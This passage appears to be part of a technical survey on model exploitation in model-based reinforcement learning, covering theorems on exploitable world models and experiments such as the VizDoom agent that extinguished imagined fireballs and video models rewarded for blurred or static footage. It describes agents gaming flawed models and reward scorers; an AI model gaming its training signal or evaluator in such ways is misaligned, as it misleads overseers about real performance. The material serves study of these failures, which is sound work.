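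Skalse and colleagues proved that on policy sets containing an open set, any two reward functions that are neither trivial nor equivalent are hackable. Their proof relies on return being linear in the reward. Return is the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward multiplied by the discounted number of times the policy takes that action in that state. Changing the reward does not affect these counts, but changing the transition model alters them nonlinearly, so the proof does not carry over to changes in the model. The gradient argument works for both kinds of change and yields their theorem as a special case.

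Every case of exploitation also yields a case of hacking. In the earlier maze, one policy follows the corridors and a second tries to walk through the wall, and the faulty model ranks the second higher. A new reward can produce the same ranking in the real maze. For each state and action, this reward equals the second policy's real visit count minus the first's. Under it, the second policy beats the first by the sum of the squared differences between their visit counts, which is always positive. The original reward ranks them the other way round in the real maze, so the two rewards are hackable. The new reward reproduces the model's mistake only for this pair of policies, and it may rank others quite differently from the model.

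The reverse does not hold. Suppose one reward gives 1 for pressing the left button in any state, and another gives 1 for pressing the right button. The policies "always left" and "always right" have opposite rankings under the two rewards, so the rewards are hackable. But neither policy's return depends on what the buttons do to the state, so no error in the transition model could reverse their ranking.

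The two theories also part ways on finite policy sets, such as the set of all deterministic policies in a small maze. Skalse and colleagues proved that for any reward function and any finite set of policies that behave differently, there is a second, non-trivial reward that ranks the policies somewhat differently but never reverses the first. It might, for example, treat two policies as equal that the first reward separates. (*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a condition missing from the original theorem, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on a single line.)

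No such guarantee exists for transition models, as a counterexample with two states and two actions shows. The agent gets a reward of 1 for going left in the first state or right in the second. One policy always takes the rewarded action, another never does, and a third always goes left and gets a total reward in between. These policies rank in the same order however the actions move the agent between the states, so all transition models are equivalent and none can be both safe and different in its ranking. For the same reason, no model in this example can be exploited. The example therefore shows only that the conditions that suffice for rewards do not suffice for models, not that finite policy sets are dangerous. The paper leaves open whether other conditions would work.

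The simulation lemma still limits how badly the model can misrank policies. If the real returns of two policies differ by more than twice the lemma's error bound, the model ranks them correctly. With γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.01, this means a difference of more than about 1.65.

### Tolerating small inversions

Many inversions are too small to matter. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* therefore also defines a graded version. Two models are ε-exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite ways and each model puts the returns more than ε apart. With rewards between 0 and 1, this cannot happen as long as the effective horizon is no longer than the safe horizon:

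H(ε, δ) = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

As before, δ is the model's largest one-step error in total variation distance. For a tolerance of 1 and δ = 0.01, the square root is √400 = 20, so the safe horizon is (2 + 20)/2 = 11, which corresponds to a discount factor of about 0.909. At γ = 0.99, where the effective horizon is 100, the same tolerance requires a δ of about 0.0001.

The proof is short. For two models to disagree by more than ε in each direction, their predictions for the two policies must differ by more than 2ε in total. The simulation lemma bounds the difference for each policy, so if Lobel and Parr's bound is at most ε, the total is at most 2ε and the models cannot disagree in this way. Setting the bound equal to ε and solving for the horizon gives the formula.

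The formula is exact in the sense that some pair of models attains it. Suppose that in the first model, a state gives a reward of 1 per step and has two actions, the first safe and the second with a 1% risk of moving to a state that gives no reward. The second model swaps the two actions' effects. At an effective horizon of 11, always taking the first action returns 11 in the first model and 10 in the second, and the reverse holds for always taking the second action. At any longer horizon, each policy's returns in the two models differ by more than 1.

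A simpler rule, which is always conservative, is to keep the effective horizon below √(ε/δ). In the worked case this allows a horizon of 10 instead of 11. Under this rule, doubling the horizon at a fixed tolerance requires cutting the model error to a quarter. The error needs to fall less if the tolerance can grow with the returns. For a tolerance of 10% of the highest possible return, Lobel and Parr's limit allows a horizon of about 12 at a model error of 0.01 and about 112 at 0.001, compared with 11 and 33 for a fixed tolerance of 1.

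To test how close ordinary models come to the worst case, the paper compares four pairs of models in a three-state environment with γ = 0.9, where the highest possible return is 10. Each policy chooses the first action with the same probability in every state.

| Relationship between the models | Model error δ | Largest actual inversion | Exact limit | Limit from the square-root rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
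| Second model trivial | 0.40 | 0 | 7.83 | 40 |
| Equivalent | 0.14 | 0 | 5.58 | 14 |
| Exploitable | 0.81 | 0.66 | 8.79 | 81 |
| Exploitable | 0.64 | 4.35 | 8.52 | 64 |

All the limits are well above the actual inversions. The pair with the largest model error has a much smaller inversion than the pair with an error of 0.64, so the size of the error is a poor guide to exploitability in these examples. These four pairs cannot show what is typical, because there are so few of them and two were found by searching for exploitable cases.

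### How far the results reach

The worst-case error δ is hard to use outside constructed examples. A maze model might be correct except for one door that doesn't exist in the real maze. The predicted and real outcomes of moving through that door have nothing in common, so δ is 1 and the safe horizon shrinks to 1 + ε. A model that is wrong about every move has the same δ.

The theorems on inversions and the safe horizon also assume finitely many states and actions, whereas a robot's joint angles vary continuously. The proofs may well extend to such cases, but the paper leaves this to future work. The bounds would still use total variation distance, which ignores how close a wrong prediction is to the truth. If a model predicts with certainty that a robot arm will stop one millimetre from where it is certain to stop, the distance is 1, the same as for an error of a metre. Lobel and Parr point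 to bounds that Kavosh Asadi and others derived in 2018 for smooth environments, in which similar states lead to similar outcomes.

The formal definition of exploitation is broader than the usual meaning of the word. For instance, the door missing from the Dyna agent's model creates a value inversion, because the long route has a higher value than the route through the door in the model but a lower value in the real maze. The agent gains nothing from this error. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with their own definition, which they call "arguably too strict". A complex behaviour that would earn a high true reward but a low stated one is unlikely to appear in training, and they consider it much less worrying than a behaviour with a low true reward and a high stated one.

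Training may also never find an inversion. The pairs of policies given by the gradient argument may be arbitrarily close together, with a negligible difference in return. Skalse and colleagues likewise write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

The earlier example with two action probabilities shows how training can succeed despite an inversion. An agent that follows the model's gradient raises x and y equally. Raising x increases the real return and raising y does no harm, so the policy improves in both reality and the model. In general, a small step along the model's gradient lowers the real return only if the two gradients are more than 90 degrees apart. Training may therefore help for a long time before it does harm, as with the planner that Tian and colleagues studied, whose success rate rose for 11 rounds before it fell. The theorems do not predict when training will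 start to do harm, because the angle depends on the real gradient, which the agent cannot calculate from its model.

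## Experiments in which agents exploited their models

The theorems do not establish whether ordinary training finds harmful inversions, so researchers must test this experimentally. They usually train a policy inside a learned model, then score it both in that model and in the real environment. In robotics, the "real" environment is often a conventional physics simulator, which is cheaper to run than a robot.

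A model can be too optimistic about every policy, so a gap between the two scores does not prove exploitation. Suppose a robot policy copied from demonstrations succeeds 40% of the time in reality and 60% of the time in a model that played no part in its training. After practice in the model, it succeeds 90% of the time there. If its real success rate is now 70%, the gap is still 20 points and the practice has worked. If the real rate is 50%, the policy has improved, but the gap has doubled, so part of the imagined gain came from model error. If the real rate is 30%, practice has made the policy worse even though its success rate in the model rose.

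To tell exploitation from ordinary error, an experimenter therefore needs to show that the gap grows as optimisation continues, and that it is larger than the gap for policies not optimised in the same model. The planner that Tian and colleagues studied meets the first condition, because its predicted cost kept falling after its success rate peaked. Many experiments report only one pair of scores, taken after training.

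### The VizDoom experiment

The best-known experiment of this kind appears in *World Models*. *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), a shorter account of the same work, adds details of the training. The task is Take Cover, a scenario in VizDoom, a research platform based on the video game Doom. Monsters on the far side of a room shoot fireballs at the agent, which can move left, right or stay still. The score is the number of time steps the agent survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 over 100 games counts as solving the task.

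The agent has three parts. The vision part compresses each 64×64-pixel image into 64 numbers. The memory part, a recurrent neural network, keeps a running summary of the game and predicts the 64 numbers for the next image and whether the agent is about to die. The controller uses the compressed image and the memory part's internal state to choose a move. The first two parts together have about 6.1 million parameters, while the controller has only 1,088.

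Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games of random play and used them to train the vision and memory parts of their world model. The memory part could then replace the game. Given each move, it generated the next compressed image, and it ended the episode when the predicted probability of death passed 50%. An evolutionary algorithm trained controllers entirely in this simulated game. It scored 64 controllers at a time on 16 games each and used the scores to generate the next 64.

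In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that stopped the imagined monsters from firing at all in some games. When a fireball did begin to form, the agent could extinguish it by moving in a certain way, which is impossible in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber point out that such a policy usually succeeds by reaching states far from the training data, which here came entirely from random play. The controller could also read the memory component's internal state, which they compare to giving a player access to the game engine's internal memory.

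They remedied this by making the model more random. For the next image, the memory part predicts a mixture of possible outcomes, such as a monster firing or holding its fire, rather than a single one, and draws one at random. A setting called the temperature controls how random the draw is. At a low temperature the model nearly always produces the most likely outcome, and at temperatures above 1 it produces unlikely outcomes more often than their learned probabilities. Ha and Schmidhuber trained agents at five temperatures and tested them in 100 real games. The table gives average scores, with standard deviations across games.

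| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random play | – | 210 ± 108 |

At a temperature of 0.10, the agent had a nearly perfect score in the model but survived no longer than random play in the real game (193 against 210, a difference small enough to be chance). This is the most striking gap in the table, but it is weak evidence of exploitation because the model at that temperature never switched to the outcome in which monsters fire, "no matter what the agent does". Any policy, including random play, should then have scored close to 2,100 in the model. The evolutionary algorithm had almost nothing to select for, and the controller never had to learn to dodge. Ha and Schmidhuber do not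 give a score for random play inside the model, which would have confirmed this. The extinguished fireballs are better evidence because the imagined score in that case depended on how the agent moved.

Raising the temperature brought the fireballs back, so the controller had something to learn. It also made tricks unreliable. A sequence of moves that extinguishes a fireball only if the model responds in one exact way will often fail when the response varies, whereas dodging works under many variations. At a temperature of 1.15, the model was harder than the real game because its fireballs moved less predictably and the agent sometimes died for no visible reason. The agent trained at that temperature scored higher in the real game than in the model.

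At a temperature of 1.30, the model was so difficult that the controller learned less, and its score in the real game fell to 753. Its scores varied less, though, with a standard deviation a quarter as large as at 1.15. Finding the best temperature required tests in the real game, because scores in the model were highest at 0.10, where the policy was worst.

### A small gap on Acrobot

Training in a model does not always produce a large gap between predicted and actual returns. Spieler and Behnke (*Dream-MPC*, 2026) looked for exploitation on Acrobot, a simulated two-link pendulum that the agent must swing upright using a motor at the middle joint. Their agent uses a policy to propose action sequences, adjusts each one to raise its predicted return, carries out the first action of the best one, and plans again. They built this version on Dreamer, an agent that learns its policy from imagined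 rollouts, and compared the two returns at different stages of training.

The differences were small at every stage, which Spieler and Behnke take as a sign that the policy may not exploit its model. They think the short planning horizon of 15 steps is probably responsible, and that replanning after every action may also help by limiting the effect of any one error. Another likely reason is that the planner searches very little, so it has few chances to select an error. It adjusts five candidate sequences once each, which takes 75 model predictions per decision, whereas an older planner they tested takes 120,000.

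The measurement covers three training runs on one task, with ten test episodes each. The agent's average return was only 147 out of a possible 1,000, so the result is weak evidence about what happens when a strong policy trains for longer. Predictions were less reliable on Dog Run, a task with 38 control inputs instead of one. A related agent's critic overestimated returns on that task early in training and underestimated them by the end.

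### Robot policies in video models

World models can now generate realistic video. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) describes Dreamer 4, a Minecraft agent that improves its policy by reinforcement learning entirely inside a video model. Robotics researchers use models that generate what a robot's cameras would see after each action. These videos can look convincing but show the wrong outcome. In an example from *WoVR*, the model shows a successful grasp, but the real robot takes the same actions and fails to pick up the object.

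Video models often make such errors before any policy has trained in them. *DreamTrue* (2026) fed 240 fixed action sequences from four robot policies to several video models, and people judged whether each imagined attempt succeeded. The success rates in the baseline models were wrong by 12.92 percentage points on average, and were usually too high where the policies were weak, because the models showed completed tasks after failed grasps. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) reports that one publicly released model could barely distinguish failing action sequences from successful ones, assigning them average values that differed by only 0.002. No optimiser had selected these sequences for their imagined scores, so these are ordinary model errors.

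Other video models rank fixed policies well. In *PlayWorld* (2026), imagined and real success rates correlated at 0.88 across a varied set of robot policies. But the same model may be less accurate about a policy that trains inside it. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) notes that a fixed simulator fails most often in the states that a changed policy visits.

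In *GroundedDream*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured both the initial error and how it changed during training. They first tested a policy trained only on demonstrations on the task of putting a bowl on a plate. With the bowl in familiar positions, the policy succeeded in 68% of attempts in a physics simulator and 60% in an ordinary video model, so the video model slightly underestimated its success. They then moved the bowl outside the range of positions in the video model's training data. The policy now failed all 25 attempts in the simulator but succeeded in 36% of its attempts in the video model. It had never trained in the video model, so it could not have learned to exploit it, but the same 36-point gap found after training might well be blamed on exploitation.

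Next, Liu and colleagues trained a policy in the video model for 50 rounds. At the start, halfway through and at the end, they took the actions from the policy's imagined attempts, replayed them in the simulator from the same starting positions, and checked whether the outcomes matched. The match improved from 63% to 80%, measured by the macro-F1 score, which gives equal weight to successes and failures. This is evidence against growing exploitation, which would be expected to make the match worse, though it comes from one training run on one task. The score also combines imagined successes that failed in the simulator with imagined failures that succeeded there, so it could hide an increase in the first kind of error.

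On a real robot, the demonstration policy succeeded in 31% of 200 attempts across four tasks. A policy trained further in the ordinary video model reached 39%, and one trained in a corrected model reached 51%. An optimistic model can therefore be useful for training if it gives better actions higher scores often enough.

Training in a video model sometimes brings no improvement. *WoVR* compares its method with an earlier one, WMPO, which raised average success on a set of simulated robot tasks from 40.5% to 50.9%. On the group of longest tasks, however, success stayed at 13.8%. *WoVR* attributes this to WMPO's model not being reliable enough over long tasks. That may be right, but the policy could also have failed to improve because the model's scores were too noisy to learn from, which would not be exploitation.

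### Video models trained on a flawed reward

In a different kind of experiment, the video model is itself the thing being trained. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward as an Agent for Embodied World Models*, used reinforcement learning to improve models that generate videos of robots at work. Two existing scoring systems watched each video and supplied the reward. Li and colleagues found four ways in which bad videos earned high scores:

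- Blur, shadows or an obstructed view hid physical mistakes.
- The robot barely moved, which left little to get wrong.
- The background became simpler and easier to generate.
- The video appeared to follow the instructions but broke the laws of physics.

One video with an obstructed view scored 0.79 out of 1 for visual quality. This is reward hacking rather than model exploitation, because the scoring system is at fault and no agent is practising inside the video model. The evidence consists of individual examples and doesn't show a growing gap between reward and quality. The rewards mostly fluctuated within a narrow range during training, and the videos hardly improved. Both problems can still occur in one system. *Physical AI* (2026) warns that training a world model to raise its own predicted reward would not necessarily make it more accurate, and a robot that later practised in such a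 model would inherit its errors.

### A collapse in a battle-arena game

*Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (Kieto, 2026) reports the clearest recent case of real performance falling during training. Its world model predicts game variables instead of video. In the game, two teams of five heroes fight across a map, destroy each other's towers and try to bring down the enemy's base. The model tracks 206 units, including their positions, health and abilities. The policy controlled one team and practised in imagined episodes of 1,400 time steps, far longer than the 15 to 20 that similar agents usually imagine. Kieto tested the policy after every update in 60 real games against a fixed opponent.

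In two training runs, the policy improved until it won about 30 of the 60 games, then fell to between zero and eight wins within four to six updates. Kieto restarted from an earlier policy and the same thing happened again, nine times in all. A lower learning rate made each update smaller but did not postpone the collapse. Continually retraining the world model on the policy's latest real games did not prevent it either.

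None of Kieto's measurements inside the model gave a useful warning. During the collapse in the slower run, the correlation between imagined reward and real wins was only 0.23. In the real games, kills and deaths both fell along with wins (correlations of 0.84 and 0.82) because the policy was learning to avoid fights. Kieto thinks the model gave heroes too much experience, a reward for progress in the game, when they played safely. The training reward also penalised deaths, so avoiding fights looked like a good strategy in the model.

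This is much stronger evidence than a single gap after training, because the policy got worse in the real game as it kept optimising in the model. But Kieto compared imagined reward with real wins, not with real reward. If avoiding fights also earned a high training reward in the real game, some of the collapse was reward hacking. In one run, removing the penalty for deaths delayed the collapse by about ten updates, so the reward probably contributed. Scoring the real games with the full training reward would show how much of the collapse came from reward hacking and how much from model exploitation. The collapse did not occur in a later run that removed the penalty and also kept the policy close to one that had done well in real games.

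Kieto also checked the original world model, which had not trained on the policy's latest games. On games like those in its training data, the model predicted about the right number of tower falls, and 71% of the falls it predicted happened. On 100 real games played by the final policy, it predicted 1.79 times as many falls as occurred, and only 29% of the predicted falls happened. This error favours the policy, which earns reward for destroying towers. However, the final policy had also trained in later versions of the model, so the test does not show that the policy learned its behaviour from this error.

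Even the retrained model had large errors that matched the policy's weaknesses. Heroes died only 42% as often in the model as in real games, where the policy lost 3.3 heroes for each one it killed. The model also produced only 17% of the real number of stuns, which briefly disable a hero. A stun came before 7% of the policy's kills, compared with 26% for the opponent's policy. Kieto suspects that the policy learned only the parts of the game that its model represented well, but acknowledges that this is an inference. The proposed test is to make stuns and deaths more accurate in the model, train again, and see whether the policy starts to use stuns and take fewer risks.

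## Experiments that found other causes of failure in Dyna-style training

An agent trained in a world model can fail without exploiting the model. Each planning update also relies on the critic, which estimates the expected return from the predicted next state. Using one estimate to update another in this way is called bootstrapping. If the critic overestimates the return from that state, the agent can learn a bad policy even when the prediction is perfectly accurate.

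Researchers can separate the two causes by replacing the learned model with the real simulator and changing nothing else. A perfect model has no errors to exploit, so any remaining failure must have another cause. Researchers have run this test on both offline and online agents, and some of the failure remained in each case.

### Values of states that do not exist

Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models*, studied what happens when a model predicts a state that the agent can never visit. The agent has no real experience of that state, so the critic's estimate of its value depends on how the critic was initialised or how a neural network generalises. They call this a hallucinated value. They hypothesised that planning impedes learning when it moves the values of real states towards the values of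 simulated ones.

They tested this in Borderworld, a 42 × 42 grid with a border of squares that the agent cannot enter. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching a goal in the centre. They gave the agent a model that was perfect except that it allowed moves into the border, and they set every initial value to 1.

Suppose γ = 0.9, the learning rate is 1, and the agent stands beside the border, six moves from the goal. The best route is worth 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. A simulated step into the border gives no reward, but it leads to a square with a value of 1, so the update gives that step a value of 0.9. The agent therefore walks into the border. It can never stand on the border square, so it gets no real experience that would correct the square's value.

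This resembles the invented door in the earlier Dyna example, but here the high value comes from the critic, and the model predicts no false reward. A policy that entered the border and stayed there would earn no reward in the model either. The model's mistake does harm by bringing the critic's high value into the updates.

Aminmansour and colleagues compared four versions of Dyna, which used either a forward or a backward model and bootstrapped either after one step or after adding up the rewards over several steps. A forward model predicts the next state, while a backward model takes a state and an action and predicts the previous state.

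| Version | State whose value changes | State that supplies the target value | Result in Borderworld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward, one-step | Real or simulated | The next simulated state | Failed |
| Forward, multi-step | The real starting state | The last simulated state | Failed |
| Backward, one-step | A simulated earlier state | The state after it, real or simulated | Failed, unless the model ran back only one step |
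| Backward, multi-step | A simulated earlier state | The real state where the sequence ends | Succeeded |

The one-step backward version can fail because a simulated state may coincide with a real one. For example, from a square beside the border, the model may predict that the agent came from a border square, and that before this it was on a real square. The update then moves the real square's value towards the border square's. This cannot happen if the model runs back only one step. The multi-step backward version avoids the problem however far back the model runs, because its target value always comes from a state that the agent has visited. If the model invents an earlier state, the update mainly affects the value of that nonexistent state.

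Each version ran for 250,000 steps, and the results are averages over 30 runs. The versions that failed collected some reward early and then almost none. After 100,000 steps, they had high values for real squares near the border, far from the only reward.

The team built Borderworld to produce this failure, so they also tested three standard tasks, Cartpole, Catcher and Puddleworld, using neural-network models trained on 100,000 recorded steps. On Catcher and Puddleworld, the three versions that can bootstrap from simulated states did worse than Q-learning without planning, and the multi-step backward version did best of the four. On Cartpole, only the multi-step forward version did worse than Q-learning. Retraining the models every 32 steps narrowed the differences on Cartpole, but the multi-step backward version still did best on the other two tasks.

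These results fit the hypothesis, but the multi-step backward version also has the advantage of spreading reward information faster. The one-step backward version lacks that advantage but still avoids simulated targets. It did well on Cartpole and Catcher but worse than Q-learning on Puddleworld, so avoiding hallucinated values was not enough there. Another difficulty with backward models is that several states can lead to the same next state, and which of them is most likely depends on the policy that collected the data.

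### Values that training never corrects

Offline agents usually practise in short rollouts that start from recorded states, because prediction errors accumulate in longer ones. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that short rollouts cause a different problem. Some states can appear only at the last step of a rollout, whatever the policy does. The agent uses the values of these edge-of-reach states in its updates but never updates those values, so their errors go uncorrected even when the states are real.

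Suppose the recorded data contain only state A, and each rollout lasts at most two steps. In A, the agent can take a reward of 1 and end the episode, or move to B for no reward. From B it can only move to C, again for no reward, and in C it stays forever and earns nothing. The model predicts all of this correctly. With γ = 0.9 and an initial estimate of 2 for the value of C, the rollout A, B, C gives two updates:

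Value of B = 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8

Value of moving from A to B = 0 + 0.9 × 1.8 = 1.62

The agent values the move to B at 1.62, which is more than the reward of 1, so it goes to C and earns nothing. More training does not help, because no rollout includes a step that starts in C. A three-step rollout would include one, and each update from that step would cut the value of C by a tenth. Five such updates would lower the value of C to 1.18 and the value of the move to B to 0.96, so the agent would take the reward of 1.

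As in offline agents without a world model, the overestimate can also compound if the critic is a neural network. When Sims and colleagues trained an agent this way on a simulated walking task, its value estimates passed 10¹⁰.

Sims and colleagues then gave existing offline methods the real simulator in place of a learned model. The table shows the results for MOBILE, a leading method that penalises the agent for entering states where the model is uncertain. A perfect model has no uncertainty, so this penalty and those in similar methods become zero. The last column shows RAVL, which they designed to correct edge-of-reach values. A score of 100 corresponds to expert performance.

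| Task and dataset | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, real simulator | RAVL, real simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 76.4 |
| HalfCheetah, mixed | 71.7 | 72.2 | 77.3 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 109.3 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 | 101.1 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker2d, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 101.2 |
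| Walker2d, mixed | 89.9 | 7.9 | 86.4 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 103.5 |

On five of the nine datasets, MOBILE lost more than 80% of its score when a perfect model replaced the learned one. Model exploitation cannot explain this. The smaller changes in score on two HalfCheetah datasets show that the problem does not always matter, even with the same short rollouts.

A simpler experiment identified the cause more directly. An agent moved a point around a plane, again with a perfect model, in rollouts of 10 steps instead of the full 30. The agent improved at first, but its policy then began to head for edge-of-reach states and eventually ignored the reward. Sims and colleagues repeated the training with the correct values supplied only at edge-of-reach states. The agent learned successfully, although the correction affected just 0.4% of the states in training.

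They also checked whether exploited rewards could explain the huge values that arose with a learned model. At γ = 0.99, a value of 10¹⁰ would require rewards of about 10⁸ per step. The rewards in the model's rollouts were below 10 and no higher than the real ones. On one Hopper dataset, for instance, rewards averaged 2.37 in the model and 2.44 in the simulator.

RAVL trains several critics and uses their lowest estimate in each update. Their estimates tend to differ at edge-of-reach states, because none of the critics has been trained there, so taking the minimum keeps those values low. RAVL has no penalty for model uncertainty, yet with learned models it roughly matched the best methods that have one. This suggests that exploited model errors were not the main problem on these datasets. Sims and colleagues argue that the older penalties worked largely by accident, because model uncertainty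 tends to be high in the same places where edge-of-reach states occur. The correlation between one such penalty and the spread of RAVL's critic estimates was only moderate, at 0.27 to 0.49 on three datasets.

The conclusion may not hold for tasks that are harder to model. Sims and colleagues acknowledge that models for these benchmarks are very accurate over short rollouts, so the models have few errors to exploit. On a benchmark that uses camera images, RAVL kept the uncertainty penalty and raised the average score only from 35.5 to 37.6, with large variation between runs.

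### Longer rollouts as a remedy

If short rollouts cause the problem, longer ones should reduce it. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) explains why. After a rollout of H steps, the agent can estimate a state's value as the discounted sum of H predicted rewards, plus γᴴ times the critic's estimate for the last state. At γ = 0.99, the critic's estimate has a weight of 0.95 after five steps but only 0.13 after 200. The value estimate from a longer rollout therefore depends less on the critic and more on the model.

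Ni and colleagues trained agents without a penalty for uncertainty and ended a rollout when an ensemble of 100 models disagreed more than a threshold. With the loosest threshold, the highest disagreement in the recorded data, many rollouts ran for 64 to 512 steps, and the average score on 12 standard locomotion datasets was 80.1. When they lowered the threshold to the 90th percentile of disagreement, rollouts became much shorter and the average fell to 22.5. In the runs that collapsed, the critic's estimates far exceeded the returns the agents earned.

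This is the opposite of the usual advice to keep rollouts short, which comes from work such as Janner and colleagues' bound. Both can be right, because a longer rollout reduces errors from the critic but increases errors from the model. Ni and colleagues needed to keep model errors from growing quickly, so they normalised the activity inside each network, which limits how far the predicted state can move in one step. Without normalisation, predictions in one test diverged after about 10 steps.

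Changing the threshold also changes which states the rollouts visit, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of rollout length. On four maze tasks, the same change lowered the average only from 43.2 to 32.7.

### MBPO and ALM on two sets of tasks

Online agents can visit the states they overrate, which should protect them from the worst of these errors, but generated data can still cause them to fail. *Stealing That Free Lunch* (Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, 2025) tested two Dyna-style algorithms with and without their generated data. The first was Janner and colleagues' MBPO, which trains soft actor-critic (SAC), a model-free algorithm, on a mixture of real and generated transitions. Without the generated transitions, MBPO is the same as SAC. The second was Aligned Latent Models (ALM), which learns from imagined sequences of compressed states and uses a different model-free algorithm.

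The tests covered six tasks from OpenAI Gym and 15 from the DeepMind Control Suite, with six runs per task. Both collections simulate robots with the same physics engine, and some tasks have similar names and goals. MBPO matched or beat SAC on the Gym tasks. But on six of the DeepMind tasks, it never improved on a random policy, although SAC learned with identical settings. ALM also failed on those six tasks, but did well on them when it didn't use its generated data.

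The paper concludes that generated data made learning less efficient on all 15 DeepMind tasks, but it also reports, in its more detailed discussion, that MBPO matched SAC's efficiency on some of them. The complete failures are a clearer result than the loss of efficiency on every task.

This paper counts six complete failures in 15 tasks, but a follow-up by the same researchers says that the first study found seven. The follow-up lists two hopper tasks, two quadruped tasks and three humanoid tasks. The extra one is probably humanoid-run, because the first paper discusses the other six by name but not that one. The researchers appear to have classified one task differently, without changing the general result.

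### Errors in the model, and a test without them

Barkley and Fridovich-Keil first measured the error in MBPO's model when it predicted the next observation and reward, as a percentage of the size of the correct answer. The error settled well below 25% on all six Gym tasks. It settled above 25% on the DeepMind tasks where MBPO failed, and above 100% on the hopper tasks. A model that always predicted zero would have an error of 100%, so the hopper models were less accurate than that. The models had trained on the data used to measure these errors, so distribution shift is not needed to explain them.

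To see whether the generated data caused the failures, they varied its share of each training batch from zero, which is equivalent to SAC, to MBPO's usual 95%. They used hopper-stand and humanoid-stand, two tasks in which a robot has to stand upright. Final returns fell as the share rose, and on humanoid-stand even a small share reduced them severely. This is good evidence that the generated data caused the failures on these two tasks, but it does not show what was wrong with the data.

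Next, they replaced the model with the real simulator on six DeepMind tasks, including some where MBPO had already made progress. The agent now learned on tasks where it had previously failed completely, but on four of the six it still learned no more efficiently than SAC. Model error therefore explained much of the failure, but removing it did not restore the advantage that MBPO had on Gym.

Part of the remaining problem was loss of plasticity, where a network becomes less able to learn after long training on earlier data. When Barkley and Fridovich-Keil reset the policy and critic every 20,000 steps, MBPO beat ordinary SAC on both quadruped tasks and made some progress on humanoid-walk, but it still failed on the others. The same resets also improved SAC, which again outperformed MBPO on most tasks.

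Differences between the tasks could also have contributed to the failures. Gym usually ends an episode when the robot falls, while the DeepMind tasks continue. *Can we hop in general?* (2024) examined this difference on Gym's hopper and reports that MBPO struggled once episodes no longer ended early, but SAC and ALM did about as well as before. Since ALM fails on DeepMind's hopper, the lack of early endings cannot account for all the failures.

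### Rewards that the model predicted as zero

In *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL*, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2025) traced most of the failures to two choices in how MBPO trains its model. They compared humanoid-stand with Walker2d, a Gym task on which MBPO succeeds. To keep a failing policy from degrading the data, they trained SAC agents on each task, then fed one agent's recorded experience to MBPO's model in stages.

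On humanoid-stand, the model predicted rewards close to zero even when the real rewards were much higher. It learned to predict the reward and the change in state with a single loss. MBPO put the model's inputs on a common scale but not its targets. If one part of the state typically changes by 10 and the reward by 0.1, a 10% error in each gives squared errors of 1 and 0.0001. Improving the state prediction then reduces the loss far more than improving the reward prediction.

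The critic learned mostly from these predicted rewards, because 95% of its training data came from the model. Rewards in the DeepMind tasks lie between 0 and 1, so no real return can be negative. Yet on many of the tasks where MBPO failed, the critic's estimates either dropped to around −10⁸ or settled near zero. With so little predicted reward, training did not steer the agent towards better behaviour, and the agent did not collect the experience that might have corrected the model.

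These estimates were too low, whereas model exploitation produces estimates that are too high. On the quadruped tasks, however, the first paper found that generated data made the critic's overestimates worse. The critic's own errors also contribute to a low estimate, so the estimate does not show what a policy would have scored in a complete rollout of the model.

The first fix puts all the predicted quantities on the same scale by subtracting each one's average in the recorded data and dividing by its standard deviation. On humanoid-stand, this almost eliminated the error in predicted rewards. The critic's estimates rose and MBPO began to learn, but it still did worse than SAC.

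The second repair has the model predict the next state directly instead of the change in state. MBPO's model, like many others, predicts the change because most parts of a state change little in a single step. On humanoid-stand, the model's predicted variance was much higher than on Walker2d, which made its generated states less reliable. When Barkley and Fridovich-Keil switched to predicting the next state, the variance fell sharply and the agent's returns improved.

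The variance may have fallen partly because the units changed. Suppose a joint's position has a standard deviation of 10 over an episode, while its change per step has a standard deviation of 1. An error of 0.5 is then half a standard deviation of the change but only a twentieth of a standard deviation of the position. If the reported variances use these rescaled units, the same error would give a variance a hundred times smaller when scaled by position. The improvement in returns is therefore better evidence than the lower variance that the repair works.

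### How far the repairs worked

Barkley and Fridovich-Keil tried each repair alone and both together on all seven tasks. Rescaling alone brought modest gains, and direct prediction alone left performance close to random. With both, MBPO beat SAC on five of the seven tasks (the three humanoid and two quadruped tasks). The repaired version also kept MBPO's strong results on the six Gym tasks.

The two hopper tasks remained difficult. One likely reason is a contact sensor whose reading jumps when the robot's foot touches the ground. MBPO's networks predict a single bell-shaped distribution for each quantity, which fits such jumps poorly. Without the sensor, the repaired version matched SAC on hopper-stand but not on hopper-hop, so hopper-hop must have another problem.

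They also tested whether filters based on uncertainty could prevent the failure on humanoid-stand. M2AC discards the half of the generated transitions on which the ensemble disagrees most, and lowers the reward of the rest according to the disagreement. MACURA discards every transition whose disagreement exceeds an adjustable threshold, even if this removes them all. Both methods failed with MBPO's original model and recovered when the researchers applied the two repairs.

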